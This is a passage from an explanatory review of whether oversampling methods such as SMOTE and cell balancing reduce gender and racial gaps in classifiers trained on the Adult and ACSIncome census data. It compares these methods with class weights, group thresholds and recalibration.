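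Which gap matters also depends on the decision being made. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. It therefore gives more weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the second invented model, there are 1.1 false positives for every missed high earner among men and 0.8 among women. If a lender used the predictions to approve loans, a larger share of the errors would favour the applicant among men than among women, even though recall is equal.

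### What to report

A paper helps readers most by printing the confusion matrix for each of the two groups, because they can calculate every measure discussed here from those eight numbers. Readers also need the number of records in each combination of group and income class before and after resampling, the classification threshold, and the same results for a model trained on the original data.

Each rate should have a confidence interval. The table shows the two invented models again, as they might appear in a paper that tested them on a third of Adult. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets:

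| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, everyone | 0.68 (0.67 to 0.70) | 0.68 (0.67 to 0.70) |
| Recall, men | 75% (73.5 to 76.4) | 69% (67.4 to 70.6) |
| Recall, women | 35% (31.3 to 38.9) | 69% (65.2 to 72.6) |
| False positive rate, men | 15% (14.2 to 15.8) | 15% (14.2 to 15.8) |
| False positive rate, women | 3% (2.6 to 3.5) | 3% (2.6 to 3.5) |
| True positive gap | 40 points (36 to 44) | 0 points (−4 to 4) |
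| False positive gap | 12 points (11 to 13) | 12 points (11 to 13) |

The intervals for the individual rates are calculated with the Wilson formula, which keeps them between 0 and 100 percent. Sutariya and Petersen also use this formula. For measures without a simple formula, they use the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the test set. When they test many groups at once, they require stronger evidence for each difference, since some would otherwise appear significant by chance.

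*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much uncertainty intervals matter on Adult. They trained gradient-boosting models on 20 random splits and compared the share of people predicted to be high earners in each group with the share among everyone else. A common rule calls any difference above 10 percentage points unfair. It flagged some small groups whose intervals for the difference included zero, and it missed a smaller but statistically clear difference in a large group.

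Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a model predicts a low income for 90 percent of the population, a group needs at least 35 members before even low predictions for all of them would be statistically significant. In a group of 35, that would happen by chance about 2.5 percent of the time (0.9³⁵). For groups that are too small, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method that gives valid but wide intervals.

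A significance test of statistical parity is not enough on its own. With a large enough test set, even a perfect model of Adult would fail it, because the base rates differ between groups. The size of the gap and its confidence interval are more informative than a verdict of fair or unfair.

An interval also covers only the sources of uncertainty included in its calculation. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of early-warning systems, published 216 bootstrap intervals, including some for a group of 42 people. It kept the trained models fixed, so the intervals reflect variation in the test sample but not how much the results would change with retraining. Retraining can make an important difference with oversampling, because each run creates different synthetic records. Researchers should therefore repeat the resampling and training with several random seeds and report the spread. Ferrara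 and colleagues add that researchers should report every fairness measure they tested, since choosing among many usually makes it possible to find one that makes a model look fair.

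## Oversampling compared with thresholds and other remedies

For an ideal model, balancing the training data has the same effect as moving the decision threshold. A researcher who wants to find more high earners can therefore lower the threshold, or give high earners more weight in training, instead of oversampling. With strong learners, oversampling has rarely done better than these simpler remedies, and it makes predicted probabilities less accurate. The choice of remedy also affects who gains and who loses, and whether the model uses a person's sex in its decisions.

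### Class weights and a tuned threshold

Researchers who propose new oversampling methods seldom compare them with simple alternatives. Intharah and colleagues' November 2026 review of 71 empirical studies of resampling found that three included a moved threshold and one included plain class weighting. The new methods beat SMOTE in 79 percent of the published comparisons that had a winner. But in about half of the 71 studies, the researchers chose their own method's settings, or the amount of resampling, using results on the evaluation data.

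Oversampling improved results in the largest independent benchmark. Kovács tested 85 methods on 104 datasets in 2019, and SMOTE raised the average area under the ROC curve from 0.857 to 0.900 with a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 with a decision tree. The benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds.

Intharah and colleagues ran their own experiments that included these missing comparisons. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5 percent of dataset-learner pairs when measured by the G-mean, which is the square root of the true positive rate times the true negative rate. It did so in only 49.7 percent of pairs when measured by the area under the ROC curve, and in 34.3 percent by the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike the G-mean, these two ranking measures do not depend on a threshold.

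The G-mean rises when a model's recall increases by about as many percentage points as its true negative rate falls. On Adult, the logistic regression of Chakraborty and colleagues had a recall of 0.42, a false positive rate of 0.07 and a G-mean of 0.62. With SMOTE, recall was 0.70, the false positive rate was 0.25 and the G-mean was 0.72. Lowering the classification threshold could have produced much the same change.

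With random forests and gradient boosting, a threshold tuned on the training data beat SMOTE by about 0.04 in G-mean. Class weights did about as well as SMOTE on every measure compared. None of ten other oversampling methods ranked people better than SMOTE.

Oversampling did worse still with TabPFN-3.5, a tabular foundation model. Such models are pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets and predict the labels of a new table in one pass. Across 38 tasks, adding SMOTE lowered TabPFN-3.5's area under the ROC curve by a median of 0.017. Without SMOTE, it ranked people better than either kind of tree ensemble.

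The main exception is weak learners, which oversampling can help, according to the review. This fits the earlier simulation, where synthetic records improved a logistic regression that was too simple for its data. Many of the Adult experiments used logistic regression, so they may make oversampling look more useful than it would be with a stronger model.

These benchmarks give little reason to expect SMOTE to improve how well a strong model ranks people, but they scored everyone together and did not measure gaps between men and women.

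### Damage to predicted probabilities

A bank may use the predicted probability itself, for example to set an interest rate. Class balancing would then be a problem even if every yes-or-no prediction were acceptable, because an ideal model trained on balanced data would predict a 54 percent chance of high income for someone whose true chance is 27 percent.

Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Of 14 such studies, nine found worse calibration after oversampling, four found no harm and one found mixed effects. Among 110 applications of SMOTE that the reviewers coded from the full text, only two assessed calibration.

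Liu measured the damage on five datasets, including the 8,000 Adult records described earlier. The larger class outnumbered the smaller by between 1.9 and 70 to 1. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting with five-fold cross-validation, repeated with ten random seeds. Lower calibration error is better:

| Training data or method | Calibration error, five datasets | Calibration error, Adult | F1 score, five datasets |
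|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.530 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.546 |
| Random copying | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.123 | 0.555 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.511 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.508 |

Undersampling had the highest F1 score but by far the worst calibration. On Adult, class weights harmed calibration more than SMOTE did, although Liu recommends class weights to anyone who needs good probabilities.

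On the most imbalanced dataset, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 records, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave nearly the same error. But drawing a balanced random sample is also undersampling, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the small training set from that of the changed class proportions. The changed proportions alone could explain the error, since a model that predicted 50 percent for everyone would have an error of 0.486 on this dataset, where 1.4 percent of records are positive.

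The last two rows of the table show two repairs, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Both use held-out records with the natural class proportions to learn how scores correspond to actual frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. By contrast, dividing the odds by the known multiplier failed to correct the scores of the model trained with SMOTE, as described earlier.

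Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the results don't show whether SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

Recalibration also undoes much of what oversampling achieved. The F1 score after either repair was lower than on the original data. Once the probabilities are back on their true scale, a person with a 27 percent chance of high income again falls below the 0.5 threshold. To keep classifying such people as high earners, the researcher has to lower the threshold, and could have done so with the original model.

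Cell balancing also distorts the probabilities for men and women by different amounts. When an ideal model trained on balanced cells gives a 50 percent chance of earning over $50,000, the actual chance is 30 percent for a man and 11 percent for a woman. A single recalibration curve assigns both the same probability, which is too low for the man, too high for the woman, or both. Separate curves would correct this but undo the balancing. Liu did not measure results separately for men and women.

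### Separate thresholds for each group

If one threshold can replace class balancing, two thresholds might replace cell balancing. Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, tested this on Adult, with race as the protected attribute, and on credit card defaults in Taiwan, with sex. The SMOTE models used cell balancing and the usual threshold. For the alternative, Gittlin trained on the original data, set aside an eighth of the training records and searched them for the thresholds that maximized balanced accuracy. The Adult results are:

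| Learner | Balanced accuracy, original | Balanced accuracy, SMOTE | Balanced accuracy, group thresholds | Worst group, SMOTE | Worst group, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.753 | 0.668 | 0.708 |
| Linear model, stochastic gradient descent | 0.558 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Random forest | 0.775 | 0.786 | 0.815 | 0.756 | 0.748 |
| Histogram gradient boosting | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
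| XGBoost | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.835 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| CatBoost | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.838 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.611 | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.561 | 0.596 |

Group thresholds gave higher overall balanced accuracy than SMOTE with all seven learners. With six of the seven, combining the thresholds with SMOTE was worse than using them on the original data. The results were less clear for the racial group with the lowest balanced accuracy, where SMOTE did better with three learners. The smaller groups may have had too few high earners for the search to choose good thresholds.

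The overall gains probably come from lowering the threshold, not from using a different one for each group, because for an ideal model a single threshold at the overall base rate maximizes balanced accuracy. But Gittlin did not test a single tuned threshold. Separate thresholds are useful for equalizing error rates or raising the worst group's score, but Gittlin did not report gaps in true positive rates.

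Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, did study error rates, on a much larger scale. Their method is called post-processing because it changes a model's decisions after training:

1. Train the most accurate model possible, ignoring fairness.
2. For each group, calculate the true and false positive rates at every threshold.
3. Choose a threshold for each group so that neither rate differs between groups by more than a set limit, and overall error is as low as possible.

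With a limit of zero, the method may have to choose at random between two thresholds for some people. Two applicants with identical records could then get different answers. A limit of a few points can make the random choice unnecessary.

Earlier comparisons often put post-processing at a disadvantage. Researchers held it to exactly equal error rates while allowing other methods some disparity, and those methods sometimes started from a more accurate model. Cruz and Hardt corrected for the second problem by "unprocessing" every model, which meant resetting its group thresholds to maximize accuracy with no fairness limit. They then picked the most accurate model.

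Their main dataset was ACSIncome, a newer counterpart of Adult with about 1.6 million records from a 2018 census survey. They trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, and compared four racial groups. The most accurate was an ordinary gradient-boosting model, and the larger of its two error-rate gaps between groups was 38 percentage points. By changing only this model's thresholds, they matched or beat the accuracy of all 1,000 models at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. The same was true on four other census tasks.

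None of the 20 combinations used oversampling. The two methods that altered the data before training did poorly, but they transformed attributes rather than adding records. According to the theory behind the result, group thresholds come close to the most accurate solution with equal error rates across groups if the model's probabilities are close to the best possible. Oversampling could then improve on thresholds only by producing better probabilities, and the benchmarks above give little evidence that it does so for strong learners.

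### Who gains and who loses

Two methods can close the same gap and still treat different people better or worse. The bell-curve population described earlier, in which men and women differ only in base rate, makes this easy to see. The table applies its error rates to the numbers of people in Adult and rounds to the nearest ten. The thresholds are those of an ideal model trained on each version of the data:

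| Training data | Thresholds, men and women | High-earning men found | High-earning women found | Low-earning men predicted high | Low-earning women predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.50 | 7,150 | 850 | 1,790 | 290 |
| Reweighing | 0.58, 0.28 | 6,580 | 1,170 | 1,300 | 830 |
| More high-earning women | 0.50, 0.22 | 7,150 | 1,280 | 1,790 | 1,130 |
| Cell balancing | 0.30, 0.11 | 8,340 | 1,490 | 3,610 | 2,290 |

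All three kinds of rebalancing close both gaps. Reweighing does so partly by refusing loans to 570 high-earning men who would otherwise have been approved. Adding high-earning women leaves men's results unchanged. Cell balancing approves more people of both sexes, but nearly 6,000 of them are low earners.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, asked which of these patterns occurs in practice. They tested eight methods of reducing bias, including Fair-SMOTE, on Adult and four other datasets, which cover criminal justice, credit, bank deposits and health care. Using four learners and one protected attribute at a time, they ran 32 tasks, repeating each 20 times with a new split of the data. Another 12 tasks combined two attributes.

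They called the group that usually gets more favourable predictions privileged and the other unprivileged. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the true positive rate of the privileged group fell significantly in 130 and rose in 19. The rate of the unprivileged group rose in 142 and fell in 11. The table gives averages over the 32 tasks for three of the methods:

| Method | True positive rate, privileged | True positive rate, unprivileged | Share predicted positive, privileged | Share predicted positive, unprivileged |
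|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 60.5% | 48.9% | 34.8% |
| Reweighing | 64.6% | 66.1% | 44.6% | 38.5% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 66.9% | 68.7% | 46.2% | 39.7% |
| Changing predictions to equalize odds | 66.0% | 63.1% | 46.5% | 39.2% |

Chen and colleagues describe a zero-sum trade-off between the privileged and unprivileged groups. Fair-SMOTE raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by 8 percentage points and lowered the privileged group's by 3 or 4. In the worst case, it cut the privileged group's rate from 54 to 18 percent.

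In the tasks with two attributes, the true positive rate for the least favoured of four groups rose in 43 of 84 combinations and fell in 4. For the most favoured group, it rose in 16 and fell in 39.

"Zero-sum" is too strong a term for these results. Equal percentage-point gains and losses would not cancel out when the groups differ in size. The total number of favourable predictions can also change. With MirrorFair, which the researchers regard as the best of the eight methods, the overall share rose by 2.3 points on average. They also report that larger fairness improvements went with larger losses for the privileged group, which is partly true by definition because the fairness measures are differences between the two groups' rates.

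Averages over five datasets also obscure the effect on Adult. Making the classes equal in size increases favourable predictions when the favourable class is small, as on Adult, and reduces them when it is large, as in the German credit data, where 70 percent of people have good credit. Earlier results for logistic regression on Adult imply that Fair-SMOTE raised the true positive rate from about 46 to 71 percent for men and from about 22 to 69 percent for women. It also produced many more false positives.

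### The levelling-down objection

A method can also make two groups equal just by doing worse for the group that was ahead. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. In cancer screening, it would mean missing more cancers in one group to match another group's miss rate. They argue that this harm is avoidable, shows too little concern for the people affected, and does nothing for the disadvantaged groups that fairness research set out to help.

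*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case, in which fairness methods applied to classifiers of face photographs lowered accuracy for every group, and most of all for the groups that had done best. The researchers attribute this to models that fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves a rule that equalizes training errors with almost nothing to correct. Chen and colleagues found training errors of about 9 percent on their tabular datasets, which may be why they saw errors shift between groups instead.

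Levelling down can nevertheless happen on Adult. Fairway, described earlier, nearly closed the gap in true positive rates (the equal opportunity difference) but lowered overall recall. If women are 15 percent of high earners, its results imply that men's rate fell from about 46 to 25 percent while women's stayed at about 22 percent, so the gap narrowed with almost no benefit to high-earning women.

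One reply to the objection is that these methods are meant to shift errors from one group to another. If a bank can make only 10,000 loans, it can't approve more women without approving fewer men. The original model gave those men an advantage, and they have no special claim to keep it. This reply is compatible with the objection from Mittelstadt and colleagues, which covers only losses that don't produce a gain for anyone else. They accept that lower overall accuracy can be justified when it improves results for a disadvantaged group.

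The objection therefore applies only to some uses of the predictions. In the bell-curve example, reweighing leads the bank to refuse 570 high-earning men whom it would have approved under the original model. If the bank can set separate thresholds for men and women, refusing these men does not help it find any more high-earning women. But if the number of loans is fixed, the refusals free money for women, and reweighing keeps the total close to the original 10,080. If the number isn't fixed, the bank could lower only the women's threshold, but it would then have to accept more loans to low earners, who may or may not benefit from them.

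Chen and colleagues' MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on a copy with the protected attribute switched, then combines their predictions. A variant, MirrorFairU, uses the combined predictions only for the unprivileged group and keeps the original predictions for everyone else. The privileged group's true positive rate was higher with MirrorFairU than with MirrorFair in 16 of 32 tasks and lower in 1. The unprivileged group's results hardly changed, and accuracy was similar in 28 tasks.

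As a result, the gap between the groups was sometimes larger. The equal opportunity difference was worse in 7 tasks and better in 2. The overall share of favourable predictions was 3.3 points higher than the original model's, compared with 2.3 points higher for ordinary MirrorFair. The researchers consider the extra point small, but a lender with a fixed budget would still have to fund the additional loans.

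They also tried lowering only the unprivileged group's threshold until both groups had the same share of favourable predictions. This was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks, probably because equal shares are a demanding target when base rates differ as much as they do in Adult.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum standard for every group. In the bell-curve example, requiring the model to find at least 70 percent of high earners of each sex would leave men's threshold at 0.50 and lower women's to 0.24. Such a rule also needs a limit on false positives because, as Zietlow and colleagues point out, a model can reach a perfect true positive rate for every group by predicting a positive outcome for everyone.

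### Using sex in training or at the decision

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's sex and apply a different standard because of it. Resampling can avoid this if the model has no sex column, since sex then affects only which records the researcher adds to the training data. But many experiments on Adult keep the column, so their models still use sex to make decisions after resampling.

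The distinction matters because US employment law has two concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing decisions explicitly on a protected characteristic or intentionally discriminating through a substitute for it. Disparate impact means using practices that look neutral but harm a protected group without justification. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that try to satisfy both by using the characteristic in training but withholding it from the final model. Cell balancing without a sex column works this way.

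They argue that withholding the sex column may change little, because if the other attributes reveal a person's sex, the model can reconstruct it and still apply different standards to men and women. They see no reason why the law should treat such a model more favourably than one that uses sex openly. Adult's "husband" and "wife" values come close to revealing sex in this way.

When the other attributes only partly reveal sex, the model favours people whose attributes are typical of women. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with invented hiring data in which employers had chosen people by experience alone, and women had less experience and longer hair on average. A method that did not use sex as an input equalized hiring rates by favouring people with long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employers would have hired.

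Cell balancing on Adult could have the same effect on unmarried people. By the earlier arithmetic, an ideal model without a sex column would accept a wife with an 11 percent chance of high income. An unmarried woman would need a 26 percent chance if 90 percent of the high earners like her were men, while an unmarried man would need only 13 percent if 80 percent of the high earners like him were women. With separate thresholds, every woman would need 11 percent and every man 30.

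*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that this affects incentives. In university admissions, such a method would favour applicants in fields that more women have chosen in the past and disadvantage applicants in male-dominated fields, including women.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that group thresholds are the most accurate way to reach a chosen level of statistical parity. On Adult, an ordinary classifier predicted a high income for 8 percent of women and 25 percent of men, so women's rate was 31 percent of men's. With a method that used sex only in training, this ratio was 29 percent and accuracy was 0.85. Group thresholds raised the ratio to 53 percent at the same accuracy. Lipton and colleagues did not test oversampling, and they note that their results do not directly cover equal opportunity.

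Whether a lender may legally use any of these methods depends on the country, the type of decision and the rules in force at the time. Lipton and colleagues described US law as of 2017, when scholars disagreed about whether openly treating groups differently to reduce a disparity was lawful. Gittlin names the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the EU AI Act as fairness mandates and argues against blanket bans on using protected attributes, but does not examine whether either law permits separate thresholds. A lender can't assume that resampling is lawful just because the final model has no sex column.

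## How far results on Adult carry over to other data

Nearly all the experiments described so far used the same 1994 census data and the same income cut-off, and both choices affect the results. In newer census data the two income classes are closer in size, so class balancing changes a model less, and cell balancing can lower men's true positive rate instead of raising it. Studies of credit and health care have found mixed results on whether oversampling narrows gaps between groups. There is almost no evidence about oversampling's effect on real decisions.

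### Rebuilding Adult from census records

Adult records only whether a person's income was above $50,000, so nobody can use the table itself to try a different cut-off. *Retiring Adult* describes how Ding, Hardt and colleagues recovered the incomes by matching Adult to the 1994 survey. Adult's documentation doesn't name the survey's variables, and there were more than 400 candidates. The researchers therefore worked through Adult's 15 columns (the 14 attributes and the income label) one at a time:

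1. Search the survey's variables for any that could correspond to the column.
2. Work out by hand how the survey's codes translate into Adult's.
3. For each row of Adult, find the survey record closest to it on this variable and on those already identified.
4. Accept the variable only if every row has an exact match.

Thirteen columns passed this test. Native country passed only after the researchers treated Russia and Guyana as "unknown". The final weight had no exact match, so they left it out. The reconstruction has 49,531 people, slightly more than Adult's 48,842, probably because Becker had used that weight to select people for Adult. The reconstruction also includes each person's income in dollars.

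### A cut-off that few women exceeded

The median income in 1994 was $26,000, so $50,000 was a high bar, especially for women and Black people. The table shows how many people fell below it and how accurate a logistic regression was:

| | Share below the cut-off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85.0% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

The first column equals the accuracy of a model that predicts a low income for everyone. The logistic regression improves on that by 9 points overall, but by less than 4 points for women and for Black people. Ding and colleagues call the higher accuracy for these groups atypical, because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

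They then moved the income cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a gradient-boosting model at each step. Accuracy and the gaps between men and women varied substantially. They also tried three remedies: a method that transforms the attributes, exponentiated gradient reduction, and separate thresholds for men and women. With a cut-off near $25,000, equalizing either the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than the cut-off or their true positive rates lowered accuracy much more than it did near $50,000. Someone who experiments only on Adult may therefore underestimate how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer on other data.

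The income cut-off also affected the trade-off between fairness measures. When exponentiated gradient reduction equalized the predicted shares, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs, there were so few high earners that the confidence intervals for the gap in true positive rates were too wide to compare the remedies meaningfully.

The same problem arises outside income prediction. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) examines models that select US taxpayers for audit by predicting whether an audit would lead to a significant adjustment. When "significant" meant $5,000, a random forest concentrated even more on low-income taxpayers than in the main analysis. At $10,000 it selected high-income taxpayers almost exclusively, but a very large share of those audits would have led to no change.

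### What the cut-off does to oversampling

Ding and colleagues did not test oversampling among their three remedies. But the income cut-off determines how unequal the classes are, so the earlier arithmetic shows what effect oversampling would have. With the cut-off at the median, the classes are equal and class balancing adds no records. Below the median, high earners are the larger class, so class balancing adds low earners. If 75 percent of people were above the cut-off, class balancing would have the same effect on an ideal model as raising the decision threshold from 0.50 to 0.75. The model would then miss more high earners, whereas on Adult class balancing makes it miss fewer.

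Cell balancing still has an effect when the income threshold is set at the median, because men and women have different base rates. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) gives an example from a sample of newer California census data, where the median income was $36,000 and 43.8 percent of women were above it. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, about 56.2 percent of men were above it.

The next table applies these base rates to the bell-curve population used earlier, with the two income classes two standard deviations apart:

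| | Men, Adult | Women, Adult | Men, California | Women, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 11% | 56% | 44% |
| True positive rate, original data | 72% | 48% | 87% | 81% |
| True positive rate, class balancing | 88% | 70% | 87% | 81% |
| True positive rate, cell balancing | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| False positive rate, original data | 8% | 2% | 19% | 13% |
| False positive rate, cell balancing | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

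With California's base rates, the true positive gap between men and women is 6 points before any correction, compared with 24 with Adult's. Cell balancing closes it by slightly lowering the true positive rate for men and slightly raising it for women. With Adult's base rates, cell balancing raises both rates but also produces many more false positives. Whether it lowers the rate for men therefore depends partly on where the cut-off lies.

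The imbalance also depends on which people are included, so two papers can use the same census file and cut-off and still start with very different imbalances. When *Smallset Timelines* kept the $36,000 cut-off but used different rules for selecting people, the share of Californian women above it fell from 43.8 to 29.4 percent.

### ACSIncome

Ding and colleagues proposed ACSIncome as a replacement for Adult in *Retiring Adult*. It comes from the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey that the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The 2018 dataset has 1,599,229 people, though another version of the paper lists 1,664,500. The selection rules resemble Adult's. People must be older than 16, work at least one hour a week and have an income of at least $100. The standard cut-off is again $50,000, but researchers can change it.

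By 2018, $50,000 was a less unusual income. Predicting a low income for everyone in ACSIncome is right 63.1 percent of the time, so high earners make up about 37 percent. In the California data used by *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), they make up 41.1 percent. The table shows how this changes class balancing. The multiplier is the number of records needed for every original high earner, and the last column gives the equivalent threshold for an ideal model:

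| Dataset | High earners | Multiplier | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 23.9% | 3.18 | 0.24 |
| ACSIncome, whole country, $50,000 | 36.9% | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| ACSIncome, California, $50,000 | 41.1% | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| ACSIncome, cut-off at the median | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Class balancing would raise everyone's log odds about half as much on the national data as on Adult. False positives, which increased greatly on Adult, should therefore increase less on the national data.

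The proportions of demographic groups also differ. The five-state sample that Andrey and colleagues used had nearly equal numbers of men and women, so balancing the sexes would change little. White people make up 86 percent of Adult's complete rows but 42.5 percent of the California data, where no racial group is a majority.

Without a sex column, a model can also infer sex less easily from ACSIncome than from Adult. Adult has separate values for "husband" and "wife", whereas ACSIncome uses a single value, "husband/wife", for both. Cell balancing on ACSIncome would then act more like class balancing and might leave more of the gap in place, so the near-equal error rates it achieved on Adult may not carry over.

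### States, years and larger samples

ACSIncome covers every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, so Ding and colleagues could check whether a remedy that works in one place also works in another. They compared the shares of white and Black people predicted to have high incomes. Transforming the attributes narrowed the gap between these shares by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Using separate thresholds to equalize the shares lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by almost 5 in others.

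"Retiring Adult" also trained models in one state and tested them in the others. Accuracy and the gap between groups could rise or fall, and a model with equal shares across groups in its training state could have unequal shares elsewhere. Results were more stable over time. Models trained on national data from 2014 were slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap stayed nearly constant, with or without a fairness remedy.

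It therefore matters whether a researcher corrects one national model or a separate model for each state. With separate thresholds for white and Black people, the national model was 79.2 percent accurate and the state models 80.2 percent, and both had almost no difference in predicted shares between the two groups. The same question arises for oversampling, because cells that are equal in the national data may not be equal within each state.

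More data didn't remove the gap in true positive rates between white and Black people:

| Data | People | Accuracy | True positive rate, white | True positive rate, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed Adult, 1994 | 49,531 | 86.4% | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 points |
| ACSIncome, 2018 | 1,599,229 | 80.8% | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 points |

Ding and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to continuing social inequality, which keeps the groups' base rates different. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size, because the year, the attributes and the relative height of the income cut-off also changed. But it is consistent with the earlier estimate that unlimited data would close only part of the gap between men and women on Adult.

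The paper ends with a conjecture that no method would do better on these data than adjusting the thresholds of the best ordinary model. Cruz and Hardt's later experiments with 1,000 models supported this conjecture but did not include oversampling.

### Few oversampling tests on the newer data

Published tests of oversampling on the newer census data appear to be rare. In the most relevant one, the comparison by Panagiotou and colleagues described earlier, Fair-SMOTE widened the statistical parity difference on Adult but narrowed it on data from Utah and Alabama, so the Adult result did not carry over to either state.

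In *The SMICT algorithm for enhancing fairness in Dynamic Datasets*, a student poster from Delft, Badale reports a larger number of tests on a different task, using logistic regression to predict employment in 102 subsets of the 2017 and 2018 surveys. SMOTE lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points from 77.0 percent. It raised the equal opportunity error from 0.0347 to 0.0351 and the statistical parity error from 0.0170 to 0.0175. Badale mentions nine classes, which are probably the survey's nine racial categories. If so, SMOTE was used to balance groups, and its tiny effect resembles what Rolf and colleagues found when they changed the share of women in Adult.

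Adult remains the standard test dataset. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 48 of 95 studies, more than any other dataset, followed by German credit records in 37 and COMPAS in 30. Its list of nine datasets does not include ACSIncome. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls Adult and COMPAS "canonical", and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses Adult for two of its six tasks.

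Some recent researchers use both generations of data. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) combines the reconstructed Adult with ACSIncome and sets the ACSIncome cut-off at the median by default. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also uses the median, about $38,000. A median cut-off makes the two classes equal in size, so neither version of ACSIncome could be used to test the effect of class balancing.

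### Credit, courts and hiring

On Adult, the positive class is the favorable one, at least when the predictions are imagined as deciding who gets a loan. In many credit datasets, the positive class is people who fail to repay. Adding positive records of women to those datasets makes a model more likely to predict that women will default, and a lender using it would refuse more of them.

Porphirio, dos Santos and colleagues, in *Analyzing Data Bias through Data Augmentation*, tested this on 30,000 credit card clients, of whom about 22 percent defaulted. They added records for only one small group, single women with a high school education who had defaulted. This group made up 154 of the 21,000 training records, and SMOTE increased it to about 5,000 in the largest version.

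Before oversampling, the linear models found a slightly smaller share of female defaulters than of male ones. Afterwards they flagged women much more often, and false positives rose for both sexes. In the worst case, a simple neural network trained with SMOTE, the sexes differed by 26 points in true positive rate and 24 points in the share flagged. Gradient boosting and a support vector machine with a curved boundary changed little.

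The difference probably comes from how these models use the new records. A tree-based model can restrict their influence to single women with a high school education, but a linear model has to change the weight it gives to each attribute, which affects everyone who shares that attribute. In the logistic regression, having a high school education rose from 27th to 2nd in importance after random copying. Shuffling the values in the sex column improved the model's predictions, which suggests that the way it used sex was making them worse.

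Raimundo (2023), in *Measuring fairness of synthetic minority oversampling on credit datasets*, compared men and women in four credit datasets by statistical parity and equal opportunity. According to the workshop abstract, oversampling affected fairness more with weak classifiers, and could amplify or create bias. Like the Adult results, both credit studies suggest that the effect of oversampling on fairness depends on the classifier.

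In the COMPAS data, the positive class is again unwelcome, since it means reoffending. Equal true positive rates mean the model flags equal shares of the men and women who go on to reoffend. As described earlier, equalizing the four cells narrowed the gap in this rate between men and women. Ma and colleagues also compared ways of making the synthetic records. When they searched for the best amounts to add under a limit on lost accuracy, SMOTE and a diffusion model left similar gaps, and SMOTE did better than weighting.

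Hiring is closer to Adult, because being selected is the favourable outcome. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) added real or synthetic records of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed the screening, which is the same operation as adding high-earning women to Adult. This only slightly reduced adverse impact, which compares the groups' selection rates, and it also lowered accuracy. If the models had little information about race, the added records would raise everyone's chances, which could explain the small effect.

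### Health care

The most favourable evidence for oversampling comes from medicine. Intharah and colleagues found five medical studies of group disparities for their November 2026 review. The review describes four of them as reporting smaller disparities in one passage but only as finding no harm in another, which is a weaker result.

On this question, the reviewers searched only PubMed, a medical database, so they could have missed studies from other fields. They screened 429 records by title and abstract across four possible harms of oversampling, admitted 27, and could not decide on another 49 without the full text. They therefore conclude that the fairness question is "not settled", and add that probabilities could become less accurate for some groups than for others.

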